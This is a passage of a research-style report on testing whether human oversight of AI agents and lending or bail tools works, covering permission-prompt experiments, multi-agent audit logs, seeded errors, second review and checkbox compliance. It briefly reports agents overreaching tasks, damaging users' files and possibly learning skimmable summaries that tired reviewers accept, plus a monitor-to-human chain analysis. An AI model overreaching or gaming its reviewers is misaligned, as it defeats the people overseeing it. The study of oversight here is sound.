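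Even these data would miss part of the supervision. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Some set limits before the agent starts, some watch it work, and some review the result afterwards. A developer who approves everything automatically may still read every changed line before using the code, but the approval log would not record this. Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so software should not treat them as a stable preference.

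### One dangerous command among the prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that measured how often people stop a harmful action. The results appeared in a product announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic was arguing that auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with an automated check, is safer than manual review.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command would not run even if the tester approved it.

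Testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Their refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. Testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943.

With so many testers, chance could have moved the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. But developers may behave differently at work. The testers' own files were not at risk, which may have made them careless, but they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful.

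The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but it could partly reflect which testers were still answering prompts that late if the vendor did not place the dangerous command at random. The post does not specify whether it did. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and the post does not report false alarm rates from the experiment.

The post also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. The 97% alone is weak evidence about the quality of oversight, because most prompts probably concern harmless commands. The difference between the two rates suggests that people engage more when they can judge a whole approach. But they may also reject a sound plan because they prefer a different one.

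Willison (2026), an independent developer, agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that people cannot safely confirm actions every few steps, but noted that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

People did much better in an independent experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and only about 6% of those the task required.

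Several differences could explain the gap between 13.6% and 59.6%. Yan's participants saw plain-language descriptions and only 18 prompts, and 39% of the actions were out of bounds. The participants may also have welcomed some of the extra help. Of the 34 people who approved every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which Yan counts as overreach.

Another group in Yan's study first wrote standing rules that allowed actions such as spending money, banned them or made the assistant ask permission. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and blocked less overreach than the people who had to decide on every action. In this group, 148 unrequested actions went ahead, and participants had approved 133 of them, so an approval log would have shown a human decision behind 90% of this overreach.

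Prompts can also give people too little information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt displayed a command but not its effect on the files. The log accurately records that the person approved such a command, but the person may not have known what it would do.

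### Decisions spread over several agents

The record becomes harder to interpret when agents delegate to each other. Suppose the bank gives application L-20417 to a coordinating agent, which has one agent check the applicant's income and another, from an outside supplier, look for fraud. The income agent leaves out seasonal earnings, the fraud agent flags the same earnings as irregular deposits, and the coordinating agent writes a refusal. Solozobov's April 2026 paper identifies three difficulties with records of such systems.

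Solozobov calls the spreading of a decision over several agents "decision diffusion". The refusal cannot be traced to a single moment when the seasonal earnings were weighed and rejected. A log with one entry per decision cannot represent this. The log would need to record a branching chain of tasks and results, and a reviewer who approves the final letter sees only the end of that chain.

The evidence is also scattered ("evidence fragmentation"). Each agent keeps its own records, perhaps in a different format and without a common case number, and may discard its instructions and working notes when it finishes. The remaining records often show which actions the agents took but not why they had permission to take them.

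Finally, it may be unclear who is responsible ("responsibility ambiguity"). The coordinating agent has nominal authority but little information about how the other agents reached their results, and the income agent works without information about the wider context. Solozobov cites the "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator takes the blame for a failure they could not have prevented. The bank's reviewer could easily end up in that position, because theirs may be the only human name in the log.

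Without extra equipment, a system of several agents records none of the six properties in Solozobov's paper. The paper proposes that every agent record the task it received, the limits on its authority and what it passed on, with identifiers linking the records. This would make four of the six properties partly recoverable. Nobody has built or tested the full proposal, and it depends on outside suppliers agreeing to keep such records. An agent's stated reasons may also differ from what produced its output.

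Claude Code has a tracing feature that makes records within that product less scattered by placing a helper agent's actions under those of the agent that started it. But the feature is off by default, and it does not settle who was responsible. In some shared chat channels, Claude also works under an identity belonging to the whole organisation, so Anthropic advises against relying on the log's user fields to identify who gave it a task.

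### The case against approving every action

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that sending every action to a person for review satisfies the letter of Article 14 of the AI Act but defeats its purpose. They note that a fleet of agents produces more requests than people can meaningfully review, and that a reviewer facing a long block of text under time pressure may just click through.

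A person who judges one action at a time can also miss a violation that only arises from several actions combined, as in Janssen's example of the two agents at a financial firm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) likewise warns that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action.

Kaptein and colleagues would instead have software evaluate the whole sequence, decide when a person should look, and show that person the relevant history. They have a commercial interest in this argument because they describe a product from their own company that does this, and the paper contains no experiments. Their reading of the law's text is also slightly too lenient, since Article 14 requires that overseers can understand the system and remain aware of automation bias, and too many prompts could undermine both.

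*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. It compares a system that sends a person five actions a day to review with one that sends 500, and finds that asking for approval more often can be less safe because the reviewer tires. These results come from a model of fatigue, not a study of people.

A simple calculation shows when selective review would do better. Let *c* be the share of dangerous actions that a filter sends to the reviewer. If the reviewer's hit rate is *h*₁ with few prompts and *h*₂ with many, selective review catches more when:

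*c* × *h*₁ > *h*₂

With the 17% and 5% from Anthropic's experiment, a filter beats showing the reviewer everything if *c* is more than 5/17, or about 29%. Even a mediocre filter would meet that threshold, although both methods would miss most of the dangerous actions.

The calculation assumes that people answer more carefully when they get fewer prompts, which did not happen in Yan's experiment. The group with standing rules answered 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but approved 67% of the overreach it saw, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. The groups differed in other ways too, so this does not prove that fewer prompts made people less careful.

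In its February study, Anthropic also advised regulators against requiring approval of every action. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in this advice. A narrower rule could require approval only for irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. In the study, only 0.8% of actions on Anthropic's public platform appeared to be irreversible. If the bank's agent were similar, a person would see 8 prompts per 1,000 actions under this rule. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

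Some platforms already go beyond asking a person to approve or reject an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator agent requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return an action to a person, who can change its details or add information before it runs. If the log keeps both the original and the changed version, the change is better evidence of review than an approval click, because the person must have engaged with at least part of the content.

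### Measuring oversight from behaviour

Mitchell and colleagues propose that organisations measure the quality of oversight by how reviewers behave. Warning signs include reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, reviews that take no longer when the agent's actions become more complicated, and a reviewer who disagrees with the agent less and less. Because someone who no longer asks questions has probably stopped reviewing, they also suggest tracking whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise.

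Existing logs could supply some of this. For example, Claude Code's tracing feature separately records how long each action waited for permission. But waiting times and disagreement rates have the same weaknesses as the bank's review times and override rates. Comparing one reviewer's answers across different actions avoids some of these problems. Someone who takes two seconds each to approve listing a folder and deleting a customer database is probably not reading either prompt.

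Mitchell and colleagues also suggest monitoring the agent, because an agent trained on users' approvals may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. They propose checking whether the agent's style changes as its reviewer tires, and comparing its account of its work with the log of what it did. They have not tested how well any of these measures predicts missed errors. Planting known errors would provide more direct evidence of whether reviewers catch them.

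The paper acknowledges that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data for performance reviews. It also cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. If the bank rewarded longer review times, staff could meet the target by waiting before they clicked.

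## How can the quality of oversight be tested?

An organisation can test its reviewers by planting known errors among their cases, having someone else re-decide a sample of cases, or checking what later happened to the people affected. It can also vary what reviewers see and check the conditions they work in. Most of these tests need information that an ordinary log lacks, such as the right answer for a case, but a good log makes them much easier to run.

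### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airport security screeners inspect X-ray images of luggage and almost never see a real bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The inserted image is the airport version of a seeded error, a known mistake placed among real cases to see whether the reviewer catches it. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle to work on radar monitors and industrial inspectors that the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed in 1964.

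The software typically inserts a fake item into 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the software immediately reveals whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without it. If not, staff search the bag or test it for explosives. The software records each fake item as a hit or a miss.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined whether these scores are meaningful, using four years of data from a European airport on about 1.2 million fake items and 728 screeners. It compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more fake items also did better in the covert tests, which is good evidence that the method measures a relevant skill.

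Screeners caught a larger share of the fake items than of the real ones, so someone who spots 90% of the fakes will probably miss more than 10% of real weapons. Scores on fake items are better for comparing screeners or following a trend than for estimating how many real weapons are missed.

Even comparing screeners takes a lot of data. When the average hit rate was below 90%, about 100 fake items per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 fake items per screener, depending on the half-year.

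The requirement grew because screeners' scores rose, which left smaller differences between screeners to measure. The data could not show whether they had become better at the job or had learned to recognise the images.

Screeners may be able to recognize the test images. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images and judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found such problems in 65% of images in which the software had placed the item among loose belongings in a tray, but in only 8% of those with a bag. A screener who looks for these oddities can get a good score without getting better at finding weapons.

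### How many seeded errors are enough?

Suppose the bank plants 40 wrong recommendations among one reviewer's 4,000 real cases over four weeks, and the reviewer overrides 30 of them. The observed hit rate is 75%, but another 40 seeded errors might have given a different result. A standard formula for the range of plausible hit rates, the Wilson interval, is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

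Here *p* is the observed hit rate, *n* is the number of seeded errors, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.75 and *n* = 40, the interval runs from about 60% to 86%. A colleague who caught 24 of 40 would have an interval of about 45% to 74%. Chance could easily explain the 15-percentage-point difference between the two reviewers' scores. With 160 seeded errors and the same 75% hit rate, the interval would narrow to between 68% and 81%.

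A perfect score also leaves some doubt about a reviewer's true miss rate. If that rate were 5%, the chance of catching 60 seeded errors in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, so a reviewer who catches all 60 probably has a true miss rate below 5%. After *n* seeded errors without a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 seeded errors without a miss.

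An overall hit rate can hide a serious weakness in catching one kind of error. If the 40 seeded errors were 20 misread payslips and 20 debts that the tool had overlooked, the reviewer might have caught all of the misread payslips but only 10 of the debts. The bank should report the hit rate for each kind of error, although each figure will have a wider interval than the overall rate.

Seeded errors alone do not measure false alarms. A reviewer who overrode every recommendation would catch all 40. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for overseeing AI in software security, addresses this by including matched cases without flaws. The bank could add 40 test cases in which the tool is right and count how many the reviewer overrides. The European airport could not count false alarms because its system recorded only the total number of real bags that screeners rejected, many of them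 for ordinary reasons such as oversized liquids.

### Making the tests realistic and safe

The bank's best source of realistic seeded errors is its own tool's past mistakes, because staff who invent errors may choose ones that are easy to think of. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. In each of the seven cases that they all missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The mammography experiments suggest that people also struggle to notice what is missing, so a test made up only of inserted mistakes could make the bank's reviewer look better than they are.

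Seeding also makes errors more common. If 5% of the tool's real recommendations are wrong, 4,000 cases contain 200 errors, and adding 40 raises the total by only a fifth. If only 0.5% are wrong, there are 20 real errors, and adding 40 triples the total. People find rare targets harder to detect, so the test could overstate how many errors the reviewer would catch in normal work. Airports regard the higher frequency as a benefit, since screeners who see more threats may stay more alert. The bank could get the same benefit if it kept seeding errors after the test.

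Reviewers may also learn to recognize the tests, for example if the invented applicants all have round incomes or the test cases always arrive on Monday morning. The bank should replace its seeded errors regularly and keep them confidential, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends. It can still tell reviewers that tests take place, as the airport did. The European airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, which may not have been enough.

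The test must not harm a real applicant. The safest option is to invent the applicant and stop the software from sending a letter or reporting the application to a credit register. Changing the recommendation on a real application is more realistic, but the bank could refuse someone a loan because of the test. To prevent this, the bank would have to hold the letter, restore the original recommendation and ask another reviewer to decide the case. Somebody should also check each week that the number of test cases removed equals the number planted.

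Each test case needs a label in the log, hidden from reviewers, so that analysts can leave the tests out of the ordinary statistics. Otherwise, the 30 correct overrides would raise a reviewer's override rate from 5% to about 5.7%.

Tests can also make people careless about real cases. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter threats only as fake images may assume a bag is safe once the software reveals that it contains no fake. They therefore recommend frequent covert tests as well. At the bank, a reviewer might dismiss a strange application as probably another test.

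### Deciding a random sample again

A second review tests oversight using the tool's real mistakes instead of invented ones. An experienced credit officer decides a sample of cases, using the full file for each but without seeing the tool's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. The sample must include recommendations that the first reviewer confirmed, because any errors the reviewer missed will be among them.

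Suppose a reviewer handles 4,000 recommendations in four weeks, overrides 200 and confirms 3,800. The credit officer decides all 200 overridden cases again and finds that 160 overrides were correct. The officer also decides a random 200 of the confirmed cases and finds two wrong recommendations that the reviewer missed. That is 1% of the sample, which suggests about 38 missed errors among all 3,800 confirmations:

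estimated hit rate = 160 / (160 + 38) = 81%

The other 40 overrides reversed correct recommendations, so the false alarm rate is about 1%. A second review can therefore separately estimate the two quantities that the override rate combines.

The estimate of missed errors is the weak point because it rests on only two cases. The 95% interval for the share of wrong confirmations runs from about 0.3% to 3.6%, which corresponds to between 10 and 136 missed errors. The hit rate could therefore be from about 54% to 94%. A larger sample would narrow these ranges, but the bank would have to pay for the extra hours. Deciding these 400 cases again already takes over 33 hours at five minutes per file. The officer could examine more of the cases in which errors are likely, such as those with irregular incomes, and the analyst could then weight the results to represent all applicants.

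Checking only the cases that software flags as suspicious can save money, but it can miss errors in the other cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of US food benefits. Even when the AI found every error it was capable of detecting, only 21 jurisdictions reached their accuracy target with AI-only review. When ordinary review was added, 27 did, because people could also find errors in unflagged cases. The exact numbers matter less than the reason for the gap, because the simulation assumed how well people and the AI would perform.

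The second reviewer can also be wrong. Two credit officers trained by the same manager may miss the same errors. In the hospital study of drug alerts, panel members often disagreed before they discussed the cases. The bank can have two officers decide part of the sample separately to see how often they differ. If they disagree in 10% of cases, the bank cannot reliably use their verdicts to measure a 1% error rate.

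An easier test is to track when people discover mistakes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies do this for random subsets of AI-generated work, recording whether a person reviewed each output and whether a defect was found during review, afterwards or in use. If reviewers find 30 defects and others later find 10, the reviewers caught 75% of the known defects. Their share of all defects may be lower, since some may never be found.

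### What auditors look for beyond the signature

Financial auditors have long had to judge whether a control such as a manager's review works. In October 2013 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, issued Staff Audit Practice Alert 11 on this and related problems. *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle* (2013), a summary of the alert by the Center for Audit Quality, a membership body for audit firms, says that checking that someone signed off a review "provides little or no evidence by itself about the control's effectiveness".

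Auditors should instead examine the steps the reviewer took to find and investigate significant differences, and the conclusions they reached. They also consider:

- what the review is meant to achieve, and whether it is precise enough to catch an error that matters;
- what size or kind of difference makes the reviewer investigate;
- whether the reviewer has the necessary competence and authority;
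- how often and how consistently the review takes place;
- whether the information the reviewer uses is accurate.

Suppose a manager at the bank reviews the tool's refusals every month and signs a report. An auditor could ask what change would prompt an investigation, and the manager might answer "five percentage points". The auditor then looks for a month in which the refusal rate for self-employed applicants rose by more than that. If the rate went from 20% to 35% in June and the manager signed the report without asking why, the review did not work that month. If the manager looked only at the overall refusal rate, the review would be too imprecise, because the manager might never have seen the change.

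The CAQ's summary adds that the auditor cannot rely only on asking management. The auditor also cannot infer that a control works just because other tests found no errors in the accounts, since there may have been none for the control to catch.

This approach suits the bank's individual loan decisions less well. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong with an application may leave no record of having checked it, and requiring written notes on 1,000 cases a week would take time away from reading the applications. The auditor could instead choose a small random sample after the reviewer has decided, and ask the reviewer to explain each case with the file open. This would reveal more than asking for fuller notes at that point, which would rely on memory.

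The auditors' own work was often inadequate. Davis Polk's *Audit Committees Encouraged to Review PCAOB Concerns on Internal Control Audits* reports that, since 2010, about 15% of the audits inspected each year had lacked sufficient evidence for their opinions on internal controls. Inadequate testing of management reviews was one of the problems. Another PCAOB report, which the CAQ also summarises, examined the second reviewers who check an audit before the firm issues it. In a number of deficient audits, these reviewers missed a deficiency they should have noticed.

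### A refused loan never defaults

The bank can test oversight against outcomes, without relying on another person's opinion. If the log has case numbers, the bank can link each decision to the customer's later repayments. To do this, it has to keep the logs well beyond the AI Act's six-month minimum.

But these outcomes are missing for every applicant the bank refuses. Comparing defaults among accepted applicants can also be misleading, because a reviewer who refuses nearly everyone will have few defaults.

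Bail decisions raise the same problem, because a defendant detained before trial cannot miss a court date. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large US city, where an algorithm recommended whether to release or detain each defendant. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain. The researchers asked whether the overrides reduced misconduct, defined as failing to appear in court or being arrested again.

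A crude way to deal with the missing outcomes is to assume first that every detained defendant would have behaved well, and then that every one would have misbehaved. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could then be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

Angelova and colleagues got a much more useful answer from the differences between judges. The court's rota assigned cases more or less at random among judges working at the same time, so they faced similar defendants but released different shares of them. Here is how the method would work at a bank that assigned applications at random, with invented numbers:

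1. The analyst takes the 80% of applicants whom the tool considers safest. The aim is to estimate how many would default if the bank lent to all of them.
2. Three reviewers lent to 70%, 80% and 90% of this group, and 2%, 3% and 4% of their loans defaulted. Extending the line to 100% gives an estimated default rate of 5%.
3. Another reviewer lends to 80% of all applicants, and 6% of those loans default. With the same number of loans, the tool would have had a default rate of 5%, so this reviewer's judgment made the result one percentage point worse.

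The analyst compares the reviewer and the tool at the same number of approved loans to separate skill from caution. For reviewers who approve more or fewer loans, the analyst repeats the calculation at other thresholds.

In the bail study, judges' discretion increased the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, compared with releasing the same share of defendants according to the algorithm's ranking. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have improved their results by choosing their overrides at random. The better judges seemed to make good use of information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker ones were more likely to overreact to dramatic events, for example by detaining low-risk defendants after someone in another case had been arrested for a serious violent offence.

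The good and the poor judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, so an auditor who saw only their override rates could not have told them apart.

The method extends the line by assuming that applicants whom even lenient reviewers refuse follow the same pattern as the rest, although Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they extended it in several ways. The method also requires the decision to have a single, measurable aim. The judges could legally consider only the risk of misconduct, while a bank may care about profit, fairness and its customers' welfare. Even with nearly 38,000 cases, most estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify who was good, so the method is unsuitable for ranking reviewers at a bank that has only five.

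Overrides can also improve outcomes. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, used the random assignment of parole officers and found that reoffending fell when officers chose stricter supervision than an algorithm recommended. The officers may have recognised risks the algorithm missed, but closer supervision might have reduced reoffending among other parolees too, so the result is weaker evidence that the officers chose the right people.

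### Hiding the recommendation at random

The bank could also have the tool make a recommendation for every application but hide it from the reviewer in a random half of cases. Comparing the two halves would show how the recommendation changes reviewers' decisions.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports such a trial from Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge decided whether to require cash bail or release people on a signed promise to return to court. In a random half of cases, the judge received scores from an algorithm and a recommendation based on them. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes this as the first randomised field trial of how AI risk assessments affect judges' decisions.

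The interim data covered 1,891 hearings. The judge's decisions differed from the algorithm's recommendations in 24.5% of cases when the judge saw them and in 30.1% when the judge did not. So the two would have agreed about 70% of the time anyway, and seeing the recommendation added only 5.6 percentage points. An ordinary log cannot separate agreement caused by the recommendation from agreement that would have occurred without it.

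Randomisation also gets around part of the missing-outcome problem. Suppose the bank randomly assigns 1,000 applications to each group:

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Loans granted | 700 | 720 |
| Loans repaid | 630 | 652 |
| Loans in default | 70 | 68 |
| Good applicants refused | Unknown | Unknown |

Nobody knows how many good applicants the reviewer refused in either group. But random assignment means that both groups should contain about the same number of good applicants. If 22 more of them received a loan when the recommendation was visible, then 22 fewer must have been refused. The change in wrong decisions is:

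(68 − 70) − (652 − 630) = −24

Showing the recommendation therefore prevented an estimated 24 wrong decisions per 1,000 applications. The bank would still need a confidence interval, because a difference this small could be due to chance. The method also assumes that the recommendation affects the outcome only through the decision, which would be false if a reviewer told applicants about a negative recommendation and this changed how they repaid.

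In Dane County, showing the judge an algorithm's recommendations did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions. This comparison measures whether the tool helps the person, while the quality of oversight depends on whether the person improves on the tool. The experiment had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how it would have performed. The range was narrow enough to show that the algorithm alone would have made more mistakes than the judge for two of the three outcomes, failing to appear and new violent crime.

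This seems to contradict the bail study in which 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, but the two studies used different algorithms in different places and made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, while the Dane County analysis did not adjust for the algorithm's tendency to be harsher than the judge. A bank therefore can't use either result to show that its own reviewers are useful or useless.

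Sometimes an organisation creates a similar experiment by accident. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. Albright explains that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. A release that later goes wrong may be easier to defend if the algorithm supported it.

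If the recommendations are good, hiding them deprives applicants in the other group of the benefit. It also slows the reviewer down. The bank could limit the experiment to a few weeks and stop early if one group did clearly worse. Alternatively, it could hide each recommendation only until the reviewer has recorded a provisional decision, although this changes how reviewers normally work.

### Interviews, observation and stop drills

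These measurements don't show why a reviewer misses errors. To find out, someone has to check whether the job gives the reviewer the power, knowledge, attention and motivation that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. At the Polish employment service, for example, confidential interviews could have revealed that some managers had forbidden advisers to override the algorithm.

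Gaube and colleagues provide a template for checking human oversight. It covers the overseers' skills, authority, responsibilities and intentions, and their tools, procedures and time. When they tried it on a hiring system, they found that the two people who shared the oversight role might each leave a problem to the other. The template can reveal a weakness like this before anyone has made a wrong decision, but it does not measure how many errors the two people would catch.

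Interviews are weak evidence of performance. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran generic checks that could not have exposed the hidden defects, so they missed the defects but still felt confident. If asked "Do you check the files carefully?", the bank's reviewer may likewise honestly but mistakenly say yes, so it is better to ask the reviewer to show how they would check a particular file.

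Watching reviewers work can reveal interruptions, confusing screens and shortcuts that logs do not record. But reviewers may be more careful while somebody is watching, so the observer should compare their speed that day with their logged speed on other days.

Observation and seeded errors work well together for testing the effects of workload. The thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that the EU limits airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, but that little was known about how performance changes over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for aviation security research, describes a study using fake threat images in which the hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. The bank could spread its seeded errors over the day and compare the hit rates at 9 a.m. and 4 p.m.

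The bank can use a drill to test the reviewer's power to intervene. An inspector asks the reviewer, without warning, to stop the tool, and measures the time until the last recommendation appears. A quick response from the reviewer does not guarantee a quick stop. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident at OpenAI in which an automated monitor flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but it took 2.5 hours to end the run.

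### Combining the methods

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* brings several of these checks together. It matches each condition for good oversight to an indicator:

| Condition | Indicator |
|---|---|
| Competence | Share of seeded errors the reviewer catches without the AI's help |
| Enough time | Typical review time compared with the time available, and the length of the queue |
| Independent judgment | Share of decisions recorded before the AI's answer appears |
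| Continued attention | Hit rate on seeded errors over time |
| Power to stop the system | Time to stop it in drills |

The framework is a proposal that nobody has yet tested in a working organisation. It also needs an experiment to test its hypothesis that checking a sample of automated actions can catch more errors than approving every action.

Pistillo and colleagues, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose similar tests for companies whose AI agents do much of their research. The companies would plant flaws in the agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden weakness, and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. They would also plant flawed proposals among the major decisions reserved for people, such as whether to release a model, and count how many proposals the decision-makers reject. US clinical laboratories already have to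 process, alongside patients' samples, test samples whose correct results they do not know.

Testing the whole chain, from monitor to reviewer, matters because even a good reviewer can catch only the flaws that reach them. If monitors flag 80% of flaws, half of the flagged flaws reach a person, and that person catches 75% of those, the system catches 30% of all flaws (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75). At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them after further automated filtering.

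According to Pistillo and colleagues, no company has run such a test on the people who review monitors' flags, or at least none has published one. Anthropic's August 2026 experiment planted dangerous commands, but its subjects were paid software testers approving an agent's actions. Airports are still the best example of combining methods in practice, because their covert tests provide a check on the scores from fake images.

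The bank could sensibly start with a monthly second review of a random sample of cases, and use seeded errors to test for kinds of mistake too rare to appear in the sample. Interviews could then help explain a poor result. Comparing outcomes between reviewers needs far more cases and staff, so it suits large lenders and public agencies better.

| Method | Question it can answer | Log fields it needs |
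|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors, with matched correct cases | What share of known errors does the reviewer catch, and how often do they override a right recommendation? | Hidden test label, kind of error, recommendation shown, reviewer's action, time |
| Second review of a random sample | How many real errors remain after review? | Complete list of cases, original file, recommendation, model version, reviewer, decision |
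| Tracing the steps of a review | Did the reviewer notice and resolve important discrepancies? | Documents opened, discrepancies found, follow-up, conclusion |
| Comparing outcomes between reviewers | Do overrides, taken together, improve on the tool's own ranking? | Risk score, recommendation, decision, how the case was assigned, later outcome |
| Hiding the recommendation at random | Does seeing the recommendation make the reviewer's decisions better or worse? | Random group, recommendation even when hidden, time of display, decision, later outcome |
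| Interviews, observation and drills | Could the reviewer realistically have decided otherwise or stopped the system? | Permissions on each date, queue length, shift times, stop command, time of the last action |

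## Does evidence tooling lead to checkbox compliance?

Checkbox compliance means producing the documents a rule seems to require without achieving what the rule is for. Evidence tools can encourage it, because collecting records is much easier than testing whether reviewers catch errors. Direct evidence about AI oversight is still scarce, so the argument rests mostly on what happened with older kinds of paperwork in employment and privacy law.

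### From a vague duty to a full set of fields

The process has four steps. At the bank it might go like this:

1. The law is vague. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the lending tool effectively, but it does not specify what share of errors they must catch.
2. A software vendor turns the duty into fields, such as "reviewer assigned", "override available" and "review recorded".
3. The bank fills in the fields. Its log holds a "confirm" or an "override" for every case, so the last field shows 100%.
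4. Auditors, regulators and courts see full fields and begin to treat them as compliance.

Evidence tooling can lead to checkbox compliance without anyone lying. The vendor chooses fields that software can check, and the auditor has limited time. As a result, nobody checks whether the reviewer catches the AI tool's mistakes, and nobody has much reason to reintroduce that check.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the best-known theory of this process. US civil rights laws banned discrimination at work but did not tell employers which procedures to adopt. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices, which signalled that they took the law seriously but often changed little. Her theory of "legal endogeneity" is that employers' ideas of compliance eventually influence how judges interpret the law.

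Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested this on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges increasingly took the mere presence of such procedures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. They were most likely to do so when the employees had little power, or when the case depended on something nobody could observe, such as an employer's motives. It is just as hard to observe whether a reviewer weighed the merits of a loan application, so judges might be tempted to rely on an approval log in the same way.

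A follow-up study, *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015), found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on these procedures without examining them. This is a correlation, and employers with good procedures may also have had stronger cases. Both studies analyse written opinions, so they are better evidence of how judges reasoned than of which employers had discriminated.

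Courts don't always defer to a procedure. The judge in the Cigna lawsuit refused to treat a doctor's button press as the expert decision that the insurance plans had promised. But EU law deliberately allows some deference, since a provider that follows a harmonised standard will be presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors often cannot inspect the work itself, so they check the organisation's system for controlling it. The organisation then reshapes its work to make it easier to audit. Power called such audits "rituals of verification". He supported his argument with British examples from fields such as finance and medicine, not with a statistical test. At the bank, an auditor who checked only that every case had a reviewer and a reason code would be performing such a ritual.

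### Legal judgements inside the software

Somebody has to interpret the law to turn a legal duty into data fields. The US law professor Kenneth Bamberger argued in *Technologies of Compliance* (2010) that compliance software leaves much of this interpretation to programmers, whose decisions managers and regulators cannot easily see. Software also requires definite rules and numbers, so it can make an uncertain risk look precisely measured. Bamberger based his argument on an analysis of the products and of the 2008 financial crisis, before which banks had trusted automated risk models.

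The bank's vendor might have written code that marks a case as "reviewed" whenever it finds a click on "confirm". In that case, a programmer has decided that a click counts as a review. The bank's lawyers might disagree, but they may never learn about the decision.

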